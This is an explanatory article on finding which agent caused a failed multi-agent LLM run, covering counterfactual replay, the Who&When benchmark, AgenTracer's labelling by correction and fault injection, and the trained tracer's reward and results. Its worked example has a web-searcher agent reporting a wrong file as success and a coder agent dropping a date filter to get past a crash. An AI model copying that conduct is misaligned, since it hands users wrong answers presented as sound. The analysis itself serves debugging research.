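# Counterfactual replay and trained tracer models for finding the agent that caused a multi-agent failure

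## Why failed runs are re-run to find the responsible agent

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding the cause of a failure in a team of AI agents. An engineer restores a failed run to an earlier point, changes one message or action there, and lets the agents continue. If the new result is right, that is some evidence that the changed step caused the failure. The method is a form of failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers began to automate that task in earnest in 2025, at first by giving a language model the record of the run and asking it which agent was responsible.

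An agent here is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and act on the results. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles exchange messages to complete one task. Often one of them, the orchestrator, plans and assigns the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a lead agent that analyses a research question and starts several subagents, which search separately and send back their findings. Splitting the work this way makes mistakes harder to trace. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that one invented fact or wrong tool call can pass through many rounds of messages, causing further failures that make it hard to see where the mistake began.

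### A failed run in six steps

Suppose a user asks such a team which district of a city had the most bicycle thefts in 2024. The team consists of an orchestrator, a web searcher and a coder.

| Step | Agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asked the web searcher for the city's 2024 theft records |
| 2 | Web searcher | Downloaded the 2023 file and reported that it had the data |
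| 3 | Orchestrator | Passed the file to the coder and asked for a count by district |
| 4 | Coder | Wrote a script that selects thefts dated 2024; it found none and crashed |
| 5 | Coder | Removed the date filter, ran the script again and got "Harbour" |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Gave the user "Harbour" as the answer, which is wrong for 2024 |

The table shows an abridged trace. A full trace records, in order, every message, tool call and tool result in a run. Each row of the table is one step, meaning one agent's turn.

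The web searcher made the mistake at step 2, in a message that looked like a success. The script at step 4 was sound and crashed only because the file held no 2024 records. Someone skimming this trace would probably stop at step 4, because a crash is easy to see.

Researchers test an attribution method on failed runs in which someone has already labelled the responsible agent and step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled step. If the label here is "web searcher, step 2", the answer "coder, step 4" is wrong on both measures. In a longer run, the web searcher might act thirty times, so a method could identify the right agent but the wrong step. An engineer would then know which agent's messages to read but would still have to find the faulty one.

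### The decisive error

Labeling the six-step run requires a rule because the run contains more than one questionable action. For example, the coder should not have dropped the date filter at step 5. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rule that most later work has adopted. The rule is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success.

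In symbols, let τ stand for the recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ[t] stand for the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step t had taken a correct action in place of its own. The decisive step is then

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[t]) = 0

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. Only one agent acts at each step, so the step settles the agent.

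In the bicycle-theft example, the rule gives step 2. With the 2024 file, the coder's first script runs and the answer is correct, so Z(τ[2]) = 0. Step 5 may also pass the test, if the correct action there is to notice the dates and ask for another file. Step 4 is less clear. A script that merely avoids crashing would still count thefts from the wrong year, but a coder that checked the file before writing any script might have saved the run. Step 2 remains the answer either way, because the rule takes the earliest qualifying step. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of correction. A very generous "correction" of step 1, such as an instruction with the exact address of the right file, would also have rescued the run, even though nothing was wrong with the orchestrator's original request.

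The definition also leaves open what happens after the corrected step. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' version, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the rule of the earliest sufficient correction but have the system simulate the later steps again, and its agents may make new mistakes. The two readings can give different results. If the coder's script also added up the districts wrongly, step 2 would still be decisive under the first reading, which assumes that the later steps come out right once step 2 is corrected. Under the second, the team would get the right file but still give a wrong answer, so step 2 would not be decisive. Correcting only the sum would also fail, because the file would still be wrong, so the run would have no decisive error.

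*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame at the point where failure becomes inevitable, rather than at the earliest sufficient correction, and takes the agents' roles into account. Suppose the bicycle team had included a checker whose job was to verify downloaded files, and the checker had let the 2023 file through. Under this rule, the checker would be responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule, the web searcher would stay responsible, because fixing step 2 is enough and step 2 comes first. Either answer could be useful to an engineer deciding what to repair, but accuracy figures from benchmarks with different rules are not directly comparable.

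### Reading the log and imagining the rest

Both readings of the decisive error are counterfactual. The trace records only τ, and each τ[t] is a run that never took place. Without correcting step 2 and continuing the run from there, one can only guess whether Z(τ[2]) is 0.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model asked to read a trace and name the responsible agent. It re-runs nothing, so its answer is a guess. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Broke the System?* that their own judge does not execute the correction and only approximates its effect by reasoning over the log. Some other methods also re-run nothing, although their names suggest they do. The method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* ends with a stage called counterfactual verification, in which a language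 model considers up to four candidate steps and assesses, without running any agent again, whether repairing each would have prevented the failure.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which this kind of guessing went wrong in the way the bicycle example suggests. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024, and it incorrectly answered "North". Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attributed the failure to an execution error by the coder at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, suggested that the problem at step 6 might have deeper causes. The actual source was step 2, where the web-browsing agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for that appeared only at step 11. The researchers chose this case to showcase their own trained model, which did identify step 2, so it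 illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how common it is.

### The Who&When benchmark

The field has mostly relied on the Who&When benchmark for measurement. Zhang, Yin and colleagues published it with their definition at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require an AI assistant to search the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

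The runs fall into two subsets. In the algorithm-generated subset of 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams automatically. The hand-crafted subset has 58 runs from Magentic-One, a system in which human designers fixed the roles and an orchestrator directs the specialised agents. These runs range from 5 to 130 steps by Liao and colleagues' count, and about a third have 59 steps or more.

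Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step over three rounds, working separately at first and then settling their disagreements by discussion. Nobody corrected the labelled step and ran the system again, so the labels are expert guesses about τ[t]. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, judged 14 of the 29 labels they re-read to be uncertain. The logs record what each agent produced but not the instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases a developer could not reliably find the responsible agent from such a log.

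Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for their main results:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops when it believes it has reached the decisive error.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on down to a single step.

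All-at-once judging had the best average agent accuracy, at 53.5%, and step-by-step judging had the best average step accuracy, at 14.2%. One plausible reason is that a judge with the whole log can see how the agents' roles fit together but has trouble locating one step among dozens of messages. The step-by-step judge looks closely at each message but has to rule on it before seeing what followed.

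To put the 14.2% in context, Liao and colleagues' comparison includes a random guesser, which finds the right step in 19.1% of the algorithm-generated runs. The three prompted judges do slightly worse on that subset, scoring between 15.9% and 17.8%. Guessing does relatively well there because many of the logs are short. On the hand-crafted runs, the guesser drops to 4.2%, and the judges score 5.2% or 6.9%. With 58 runs in that subset, those two scores correspond to three and four correct steps, too small a difference to rank the methods by. Agent accuracy looks better, with the all-at-once judge well ahead of chance on both subsets.

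These numbers are from 2025 and no longer reflect what a language model can do with a log. By October 2026, Liao and colleagues had reached a step accuracy of 50.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and 32.8% on the hand-crafted ones. The early results still shaped much of the later work, because they suggested that reading the log alone might be the wrong method.

### Testing a suspect, or training a model to find one

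One response, counterfactual replay, was to carry out the correction. An engineer or a program restores a run to a chosen step, deliberately changes that step, and lets the system continue to a new outcome. The change, such as an edited message, is called the intervention. The unchanged steps before it are the prefix, and the new steps the agents generate after it are the continuation. To test the web searcher in the bicycle run, the engineer keeps step 1, replaces the message at step 2 with one that delivers the 2024 file, and restarts the orchestrator from step 3.

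Ma and colleagues built their debugging system around this idea, treating the culprit that a judge names as an untested hypothesis. The hypothesis gains support if an edit at the suspected step makes the failure go away, and loses support if the agents follow the edit faithfully and the run still fails. The system can therefore work even if the judge is wrong fairly often, provided that someone checks its answers.

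Replay does not automatically produce much better attributions. Chen and colleagues tested it on 220 of their own failed runs, for which they had complete traces and working copies of the systems. A language-model agent that could only search the traces reached a step accuracy of 30.3%. Letting it also re-run the system from its candidate steps and try out alternatives raised step accuracy to 33.3%, or six more runs, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system had made a far larger difference, raising the trace-searching agent's step accuracy from 17% to 30.3%. Replay may have helped so little because it could only confirm or reject candidates that the agent had already proposed from reading the traces. It may also have been limited by the labels, which came from experts applying the rule about inevitable failure, so a step that replay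 showed to be repairable could still count as a wrong answer.

Replay also requires a system that still runs and can return to an earlier state, and a way to tell whether the new outcome is right. An engineer who has only a log of the failed run therefore cannot replay it.

The other response uses replay only before diagnosis, to make training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues corrected failed runs step by step until one correction made the run succeed, and recorded that step as the label. They added examples by fault injection, which means inserting an error into a successful run so that the cause of the resulting failure is known. In the bicycle case, one would take a run in which the web searcher had found the 2024 file, swap in the 2023 file, and keep the result if the team then failed. They used more than 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways to train a tracer model, which names the responsible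 agent and step from a trace. Once trained, the tracer only reads the trace, as a prompted judge does, and needs no working copy of the system that failed. But it learns to assign blame from the replays, so any mistakes in their labels pass into the model.

Both responses therefore infer a cause from a changed outcome, and that inference can be wrong because outcomes also change by chance. Language models normally pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, so a team that starts twice from the same point may act differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that models on shared servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove this randomness. Suppose an engineer suspects the orchestrator in the bicycle run, rewords its harmless request at step 1, and gets the right answer. The rewording may not be the reason, because every later step was also re-run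 and the web searcher may have happened to click on the right file this time. Success on a re-run in which nobody corrected anything is called spontaneous recovery, and *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports it within three attempts in 6.9% of the 536 failures studied. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo re-run, which starts from the same step with the original action left in place. If the bicycle team succeeds in three re-runs out of ten with the reworded request and in three out of ten with the original one, the re-runs give no evidence against the orchestrator. A re-run can also fail even after the true culprit's action is corrected, because an agent makes a new mistake at a later step.

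## AgenTracer: labelling failed runs by correcting each step in turn

A tracer model learns from failed runs labelled with the agent that caused the failure. In 2025 there were few such runs beyond the 184 in Who&When. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built AgenTracer to produce these labels without human annotators. They released it in September 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

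AgenTracer makes labels by correcting failed runs and by injecting faults into successful ones. Unlike the labels in Who&When, each label is therefore based on an actual change in outcome, but it is harder to establish whether the edited step caused that change.

### The scan through a failed run

A second language model, the analyser, writes the corrections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The analyser sees the trace, any errors that tools or code returned during the run, and the correct answer to the task. The scan then goes through the run from the beginning:

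1. The analyser proposes a corrected action for the first step. The correction should be minimal, meaning that it repairs the local error without giving away the complete solution.
2. The pipeline puts the corrected action in place of the original one, and the team generates all the later steps afresh.
3. A checker compares the new final result with the correct answer.
4. If the result is right, the pipeline records that step and its agent as the label and stops. If it is wrong, the pipeline puts the original action back and tries the next step.

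In the bicycle-theft run, the web searcher downloaded the 2023 file at step 2, and the team answered "Harbour". Suppose the correct answer is "Old Town". If everything goes well, the scan needs two re-runs:

| Step tested | Correction | What the team then does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks for "theft records for 2024, by district" | The web searcher downloads the 2023 file again, and the team answers "Harbour" | Wrong, so the scan moves on |
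| 2 | The web searcher downloads the 2024 file | The coder's first script works, and the team answers "Old Town" | Right, so the label is "web searcher, step 2" |

The pipeline never tests steps 3 to 6, because a later success could not change the label. It also undoes each correction before testing the next step. The orchestrator's original request is restored before step 2 is tested, so the rewording at step 1 does not contribute to the success there. The pipeline needs one re-run for every step up to the culprit, so labelling a long run can take many re-runs.

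A failed run gets no label if no single correction makes it succeed. In the version of the bicycle run where the coder also adds up the districts wrongly, the scan would reach the end without finding such a correction, and the run would be left out of the training data. A tracer trained on the scan's labels therefore learns only from failures that one correction could fix, although real teams presumably also produce failures that need more than one.

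The September 2025 version of the paper contains a slip in the formula that defines these labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write Ω(τ) for the outcome of a run τ, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They write R(τ, t, a′) for the run that follows when the action a′ replaces the original one at step t. Their formula then selects the steps for which

Ω(τ) = 1 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 0

Read literally, this formula describes a successful run that a "correction" causes to fail. The condition should be Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1, and the label should go to the smallest t that meets it. The likely source of the error is the formula in the Who&When paper, which has the same form but uses 1 for failure. AgenTracer's pseudocode correctly stops the scan when the new run succeeds, so the error probably didn't affect the data. Papernotes, a website of paper summaries, gives the correct formula in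 its notes on the ICLR version, but those notes get several model names wrong, so they are only weak evidence that the paper itself now has the correct formula.

### Failures made from successful runs

The scan can label only runs that failed on their own. To get more examples, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used fault injection on successful runs. The pipeline picks a few steps of a run at random, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrites the action at one of them to contain an error. The agents then continue from that step. If the final result is wrong, the corrupted step and its agent become the label. If the agents still succeed, perhaps because a later agent caught the error, the pipeline tries another of the chosen steps.

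The instructions to DeepSeek-R1 include a small programming example in which a function should return a tuple, a fixed list of values in Python, with a dictionary added at the end. The suggested sabotage includes returning an ordinary list instead, adding the dictionary twice, and leaving it out. Any of these would probably fail the task's tests, and the agent that wrote the function would be the culprit.

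Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat the injected step as the decisive error "by definition". This assumption is safe if the fault is severe and the team would otherwise have succeeded again. But the team regenerates every step after the fault, and a team that succeeded once may not succeed every time. Suppose it solves a task in six out of ten attempts from a given step. A harmless change at that step would still be followed by failure in four out of ten attempts, and the pipeline would record the change as the cause. The risk is probably small for a function that returns the wrong type of value. It is larger for a long web search, where the team has many other ways to fail. Re-running the successful run from the same step without the fault would show how often the team fails anyway, but the algorithm does not do this.

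The injection prompt in the paper's appendix also differs from the algorithm, which draws steps at random. The prompt has the model find the "most critical step" of the run and concentrate on steps that write code or make key algorithmic decisions. If the pipeline used the prompt as printed, the injected errors are in steps that a language model picked as important, and a tracer could find them partly by learning which steps look important.

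### The TracerTraj-2.5K dataset

Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined the labels from both routes into a dataset called TracerTraj-2.5K, which has 2,476 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. Developers configure three of these systems, MetaGPT, AutoGen and Smolagents, by hand. AgentPrune automates part of the design, and AFlow and OWL-Workforce automate all of it.

| Domain | Task sets | Multi-agent systems | Runs collected | Runs labelled |
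|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | MBPP+, KodCode, Blackjack | MetaGPT, AutoGen, AgentPrune | 2,170 | 1,288 |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | AgentPrune, AFlow, AutoGen | 1,185 | 630 |
| General tasks | GAIA, HotpotQA | Smolagents, OWL-Workforce | 1,300 | 558 |

The paper's main text refers to six task sets. Only the appendix includes a seventh, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

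Just over half of the labelled runs are coding tasks, and less than a quarter are general tasks like those in Who&When. Coding and mathematics suit the method because a program can check the final result exactly and with little computation. The share of collected runs that received a label is also lower for general tasks (43%) than for coding (59%). Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but general tasks may more often fail for several reasons at once, so that no single correction is enough.

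The AgenTracer paper also does not report how many labels came from the scan and how many from injection. The proportion would be useful to know because injected errors have known locations but may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own, while the scan works on natural mistakes but has to locate them.

### Corrections from an analyser that knows the answer

The analyser has to detect a mistake that the team missed, and having the correct answer helps. But with the answer, it can also make a failed run succeed by editing a step that was not wrong.

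In the bicycle-theft run, the analyser can see before it edits anything that the web searcher will download a file from the wrong year, so at step 1 it might rewrite the orchestrator's request as "Find the 2024 theft records, and check the dates in the file before you report back." The edit is short and does not mention Old Town. The web searcher checks the dates, notices the mistake and finds the right file. Because the team now succeeds, the scan stops and the run is labelled "orchestrator, step 1".

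The new request may well be a good repair, since a team that always checked its files would fail less often. But it is poor evidence of who made the mistake, because the orchestrator asked for the right records and the web searcher fetched the wrong ones. A tracer trained on many labels like this could learn to blame whichever agent gives the instructions.

The formal definition allows the label because it does not require the original action to have been a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues even define the replacement as a "theoretically perfect" action. A perfect first message could warn the team about every error it was going to make, so a perfect analyser would put most labels on the first step. The labels are informative only to the extent that the analyser corrects the step itself without adding warnings about later errors.

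The requirement for minimal edits is meant to keep the analyser from correcting too much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say only briefly that the correction should fix the local error without revealing the complete solution. They also want attribution to separate the error that made the run fail from the smaller flaws around it. An edit that rewrote the plan for the whole task could not do that, because it would repair everything at once. If the analyser wrote the answer into the first message, nearly every run would succeed and the labels would be worthless.

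The pipeline enforces this restriction only through repeated instructions in the prompt to give guidance on how to fix the error, not the complete solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe no limit on the size of an edit and no second check for leaked information. The prompt does require a detailed reason why the step is wrong, but a model told that the run failed can probably find something to criticise in most steps.

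A ban on complete solutions still allows partial ones. In a word problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a corrected first step might supply an intermediate total that leaves only one subtraction to do. In a coding task, the advice to "handle the empty list" might reveal to the engineer which hidden test the program had failed. The ban would also allow the warning about dates in the bicycle run, which isn't part of the solution but relies on knowledge of what went wrong later, which no agent could have had at step 1.

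Because the scan starts at the beginning, any such leak biases the labels toward the agents that act first, which in many teams are the planners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report how many labels fall on the first step or on each role, which would give a rough idea of the problem.

The appendix complicates this objection, because the analyser's prompt also describes a different procedure from the algorithm. In the algorithm, the pipeline chooses the step and the analyser only writes a correction for it. The prompt, which covers programming tasks, tells the analyser to read the entire history and name the mistaken step, the agent, the reason and a suggested fix. Leaks like the one in the bicycle example might be rarer under this procedure, because an analyser that looks for the most likely mistake has less reason to rewrite a sound first message than one that must propose a correction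 for every step in turn.

Each label would then be the choice of a judge that had been given the answer, confirmed by a re-run, with no guarantee that the step was the earliest one whose correction would fix the run. In the bicycle run, such a judge might pick step 5, where the coder dropped the date filter. If the coder instead flagged the dates and asked for another file, the re-run could succeed and confirm the wrong label. The prompt has blanks for a previous diagnosis and for a constraint on the history, which might steer repeated diagnoses towards earlier steps, but the appendix does not show what fills them.

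### One re-run per step

Chance can also produce a wrong label, even if the analyser leaks nothing. The algorithm re-runs the team once for each correction and includes no placebo re-runs of the kind Canale and Soulis use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't describe repeated runs or a human check of the finished labels. The remaining instructions in the analyser's prompt cover bookkeeping, such as checking that the named step exists and that the named agent acted there.

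If a harmless rewording at step 1 of the bicycle run coincides with a lucky click by the web searcher, the scan stops one step too early. If the coder makes a new mistake after the analyser has corrected step 2, the scan moves past the true culprit and might stop at step 5 or find nothing. In a long run, early labels are probably the more common error, because the replay can succeed by luck at any step before the culprit, whereas the culprit is tested only once.

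Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested the rule of stopping at the earliest single success. They worked with single agents rather than teams, in two text environments where they could restore any earlier point exactly. One was a small grid where the agent has to fetch a gem from behind a locked door and avoid a trap that ends the episode. The other was ALFWorld, a simulated household. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent and kept only failures where changing a single action could help.

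For each failure, they chose a fixed set of replacement actions at three or four points in the run. Each replacement's net gain is the increase in the chance of success compared with keeping the original action. They estimated it by running the agent from each option 40 times in the grid and 30 times in ALFWorld. They then compared the replacement the rule would choose with the one the agent's repeated runs favoured.

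| | Grid | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain when choosing by many re-runs | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Loss when choosing at random | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Loss when stopping at the earliest single success | 0.58 | 0.25 |

In the grid, the rule did little better than a random choice. It missed 0.58 of an available gain of 0.66, which Liao and Liang attribute to early successes that were often due to luck. The rule did much better in ALFWorld. One likely reason is that ALFWorld has no irreversible actions, so a repair near the start can still help. In the grid, the best place to intervene is often just before the agent steps on the trap, and a rule biased towards early steps tends to miss it.

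Another measurement from ALFWorld suggests why scanning forward is a problem. With the original action left in place, the agent went on to succeed 19% of the time from the earliest of the three points and 8% from the latest. An agent restarted earlier has more steps left in which to do something different, so a forward scan starts where a run is most likely to succeed even without a correction.

These results do not give an error rate for TracerTraj, because Liao and Liang measured how much a chosen repair helps, not who made the mistake. They also took only the stopping rule from AgenTracer and applied it to replacement actions that its analyser had not produced. The analyser knows the correct answer, so its corrections should succeed more often, both because more of them fix real mistakes and because some leak the answer. Still, the experiment shows that the first success in a scan can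 be a very poor guide to the step most worth changing, and AgenTracer has no safeguard against this.

More re-runs would reduce the noise but might not remove it. Liao and Liang split the ALFWorld agent's repeated runs into two halves and used each half to find the point where a repair helped most. Both halves gave the same point in only 62% of failures. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B did the re-runs, the resulting point matched the smaller agent's in 32%. A label from replay therefore depends partly on which model continues the run. A team with a more careful coder might notice the missing 2024 records at step 4 and recover without a correction at step 2.

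One could estimate how often the scan goes wrong by running it on AgenTracer's own injected failures and counting how often it stops before the injected step. The location of the error is known in those runs, at least when the fault is severe enough that the run is unlikely to have failed by chance. Each early stop would come from either a leak or a lucky continuation. Several placebo re-runs from the same step, with the original action in place, would help to tell these apart, because frequent success would suggest luck rather than a leak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

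## AgenTracer-8B: the trained model and its margin over prompted judges

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their tracer model, AgenTracer-8B, on about nine tenths of their labelled runs. They started from Qwen3-8B, the open model that named the coder as the cause in the infant-formula case. The tracer has eight billion parameters, so it can run on one graphics card. Most of the prompted judges they compared it with are far larger.

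### How the reward scores an answer

AgenTracer-8B is trained with reinforcement learning. The model reads a failed run and answers, a program scores the answer against the label, and the model's parameters shift towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The model never sees a worked diagnosis, so only the score shapes the reasoning it writes before answering.

An answer earns nothing unless it has the required format, which is a marked section of reasoning followed by a marked answer giving one agent and one step. For an answer in that format, the reward is

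R = ½ · r + ½ · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here r is 1 if the named agent matches the label and 0 if it does not, and d is the number of steps between the named step and the labelled one. The constant σ controls how quickly credit falls with distance, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the bicycle-theft run had been much longer and its label was "web searcher, step 20":

| Answer | Agent | Steps off | Reward |
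|---|---|---|---|
| Web searcher, step 20 | Right | 0 | 1.00 |
| Web searcher, step 21 | Right | 1 | 0.80 |
| Web searcher, step 22 | Right | 2 | 0.57 |
| Web searcher, step 40 | Right | 20 | 0.50 |
| Orchestrator, step 19 | Wrong | 1 | 0.30 |
| Coder, step 35 | Wrong | 15 | 0.00 |

Naming the right agent earns half of the total reward, even if the step is wrong. In a team of three or four agents, the agent is easier to identify than the step, so this half gives the model something to learn from before it can locate steps. The exponential term adds partial credit for steps close to the correct one, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues say stabilises training. But with σ at 1, that credit extends only a few steps from the correct one. In a run of 60 steps, an answer 5 steps off earns practically the same as one 40 steps off.

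The reward also does not check whether the named agent acted at the named step. Suppose the web searcher acted at steps 20 and 22, the orchestrator acted at step 21, and the model considers the two web-searcher steps equally likely to have caused the failure. Naming either of them earns 0.78 on average. Naming "web searcher, step 21" earns 0.80 in either case, even though that answer cannot be right. The difference is small, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report whether the model learned to hedge like this.

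### Learning from eight answers at a time

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same question, so it needs no second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be. AgenTracer-8B writes eight answers for every trace during training. In standard GRPO, the advantage of answer k is

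A(k) = (R(k) − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose that, of eight answers to the long bicycle run, one is exactly right, one is one step off, three correctly name the web searcher but pick a distant step, and three wrongly name the coder and also pick a distant step. The mean reward is 0.41. The exact answer has an advantage of 1.64 and the near miss 1.09. The three answers with only the agent right have 0.24, so the update reinforces them slightly, and the three that name the coder have −1.15. Later in training, when nearly all eight answers name the right agent, the mean rises above 0.50. An answer with only the agent right is then below average, and the model can improve further only by locating the step. But if all eight answers name the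 right agent and miss the step by a wide margin, they all receive 0.50, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that trace. This is most likely in long runs.

The September 2025 version of the paper prints this formula with the highest of the eight rewards in place of the mean. This is probably a misprint, because the printed formula would give the best answer an advantage of zero and nearly every other answer a negative one, so training would only discourage answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also don't list this change among their two departures from standard GRPO. They drop the penalty that normally keeps a trained model close to the original, and they gradually tighten the limit on how far one update can move the model, down to a fifth of its starting value.

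### Results on Who&When

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the tracer on Who&When, whose runs it had not seen in training, and gave the prompted judges the entire log at once. They ran every model twice, with and without the correct answer to the task. The second condition is closer to practice, because an engineer often doesn't know the right answer. These are the step accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, without |
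|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.72 | 3.45 | 3.97 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 29.52 | 21.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.72 | 6.90 | 29.52 | 25.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.29 | 6.90 | 31.32 | 29.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.24 | 18.97 | 40.65 | 38.83 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.68 | 20.68 | 42.86 | 37.30 |

Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B's ability to find the step that caused the failure. On the 58 hand-crafted runs, the original model found the right step in one or two, and the trained model found it in twelve. Agent accuracy improved much less, from 62.07% to 69.10% when the model was given the answer and from 58.60% to 63.82% when it wasn't, but the original model could already name the right agent in most runs.

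AgenTracer-8B's lead over the best prompted judge is much smaller. On the hand-crafted runs, it found the correct step in twelve runs both with and without the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in ten with the answer and eleven without. On the algorithm-generated runs without the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 had better step accuracy than AgenTracer-8B, and DeepSeek-R1 had better agent accuracy, at 65.08% against 63.73%.

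A lead of one or two runs can easily come from chance. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna three times on the same hand-crafted runs, also giving it the entire log at once. The model's step accuracy averaged 18.39%, with a standard deviation of 5.69 points, or about three runs.

The all-at-once prompt also puts the judges at a disadvantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose it as the most stable and effective, but the step-by-step prompt had been better at finding the faulty step in the original Who&When experiments. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both prompts on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Average step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs was 3.74% with the all-at-once prompt and 13.46% with the step-by-step one. On the algorithm-generated runs, it was 20.77% and 27.72%. Switching prompts therefore changed average step accuracy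 by more than AgenTracer-8B's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.

The tracer's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs was the same with and without the answer, which is unusual in the table. This is possibly because it never learned to use the answer, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe its input as the trace and the feedback from tools and code. The answer did not reliably help the prompted judges either. It nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score on the hand-crafted runs but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's.

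### The advertised 18-point lead

The paper's abstract claims a lead of up to 18.18% over models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When, and the introduction gives this figure as the lead over Gemini. No pair of scores in the September 2025 results gives that number. The largest lead over Gemini is 17.38 percentage points (69.10% against 51.72%), for agent accuracy on the hand-crafted runs with the answer supplied. The introduction's other figure, a lead of 12.21 points over DeepSeek-R1, matches the results for the same measure and condition. The 18.18% may be left over from an earlier set of results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeat it in the abstract of the ICLR version.

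In step accuracy, the largest lead over Gemini is 13.78 points, and the largest over Claude Sonnet 4 is 3.44, so a reader who took 18.18% as the improvement in finding the faulty step would overestimate it. That mistake would matter more than the difference of 0.8 points.

### What numbering the steps did for GPT-4o

Ma and colleagues repeated the original Who&When experiment to find out why step accuracy was so low. After reading the judge's errors, they made two small changes to the all-at-once prompt. They numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance the human annotators had followed. With the correct answer supplied, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs rose from 6% (three or four runs) to 24% (about fourteen). AgenTracer-8B found the correct step in twelve runs under the same condition.

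Step numbers probably help because a judge has to return one, and if the log doesn't include them, it must count dozens of long messages. It can pick the right message and still be marked wrong because it miscounted. The annotators' guidance supplies the rule about the earliest sufficient correction. Without that rule, a judge may name the most visible error, such as the crash at step 4 of the bicycle run.

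Qwen3-8B's scores before training suggest that it had one or both of these problems. On the algorithm-generated runs, it named the right agent about 60% of the time but the right step only 4% to 6% of the time, while random guessing found the step 19.1% of the time in Liao and colleagues' comparison. A model that merely understood the logs badly should score near chance. Scoring so far below chance requires a consistent error, such as counting steps from one when the labels count from zero, or always choosing a late symptom.

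Some of what Qwen3-8B learned in training may therefore have been how to number steps and which error to report. The reward is well suited to teaching this, because a model that is always one step off earns 0.80 and can get the remaining 0.20 only by correcting its count. Ma and colleagues achieved an improvement of similar size in a larger model, without any training, by adding a few lines to the prompt.

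It is unclear how much of the tracer's improvement would remain after that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report how the untrained Qwen3-8B performs with numbered steps and the annotators' guidance. A score of 15% would mean that most of the gain came from instructions, while a score still near 3% would mean that training taught the model something about failures that instructions could not. The paper's appendix includes the prompts used to make the labels but not the one given to the judges, so the judges may or may not have seen numbered steps. Whatever the source of the gain, the trained model is much cheaper to run than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

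Ma and colleagues also found that the labels limit how high any method can score. On the 15 GAIA runs whose labels they considered certain, GPT-4o found the labelled step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 with uncertain labels, the figures were 24% and 7%. These numbers may exaggerate the effect, because the doubts arose while they were comparing the labels with the models' answers, and they might have looked harder at labels that the models disagreed with. But if even half of the doubts are justified, a lead of one or two runs on this benchmark could come from matching disputed labels more often.

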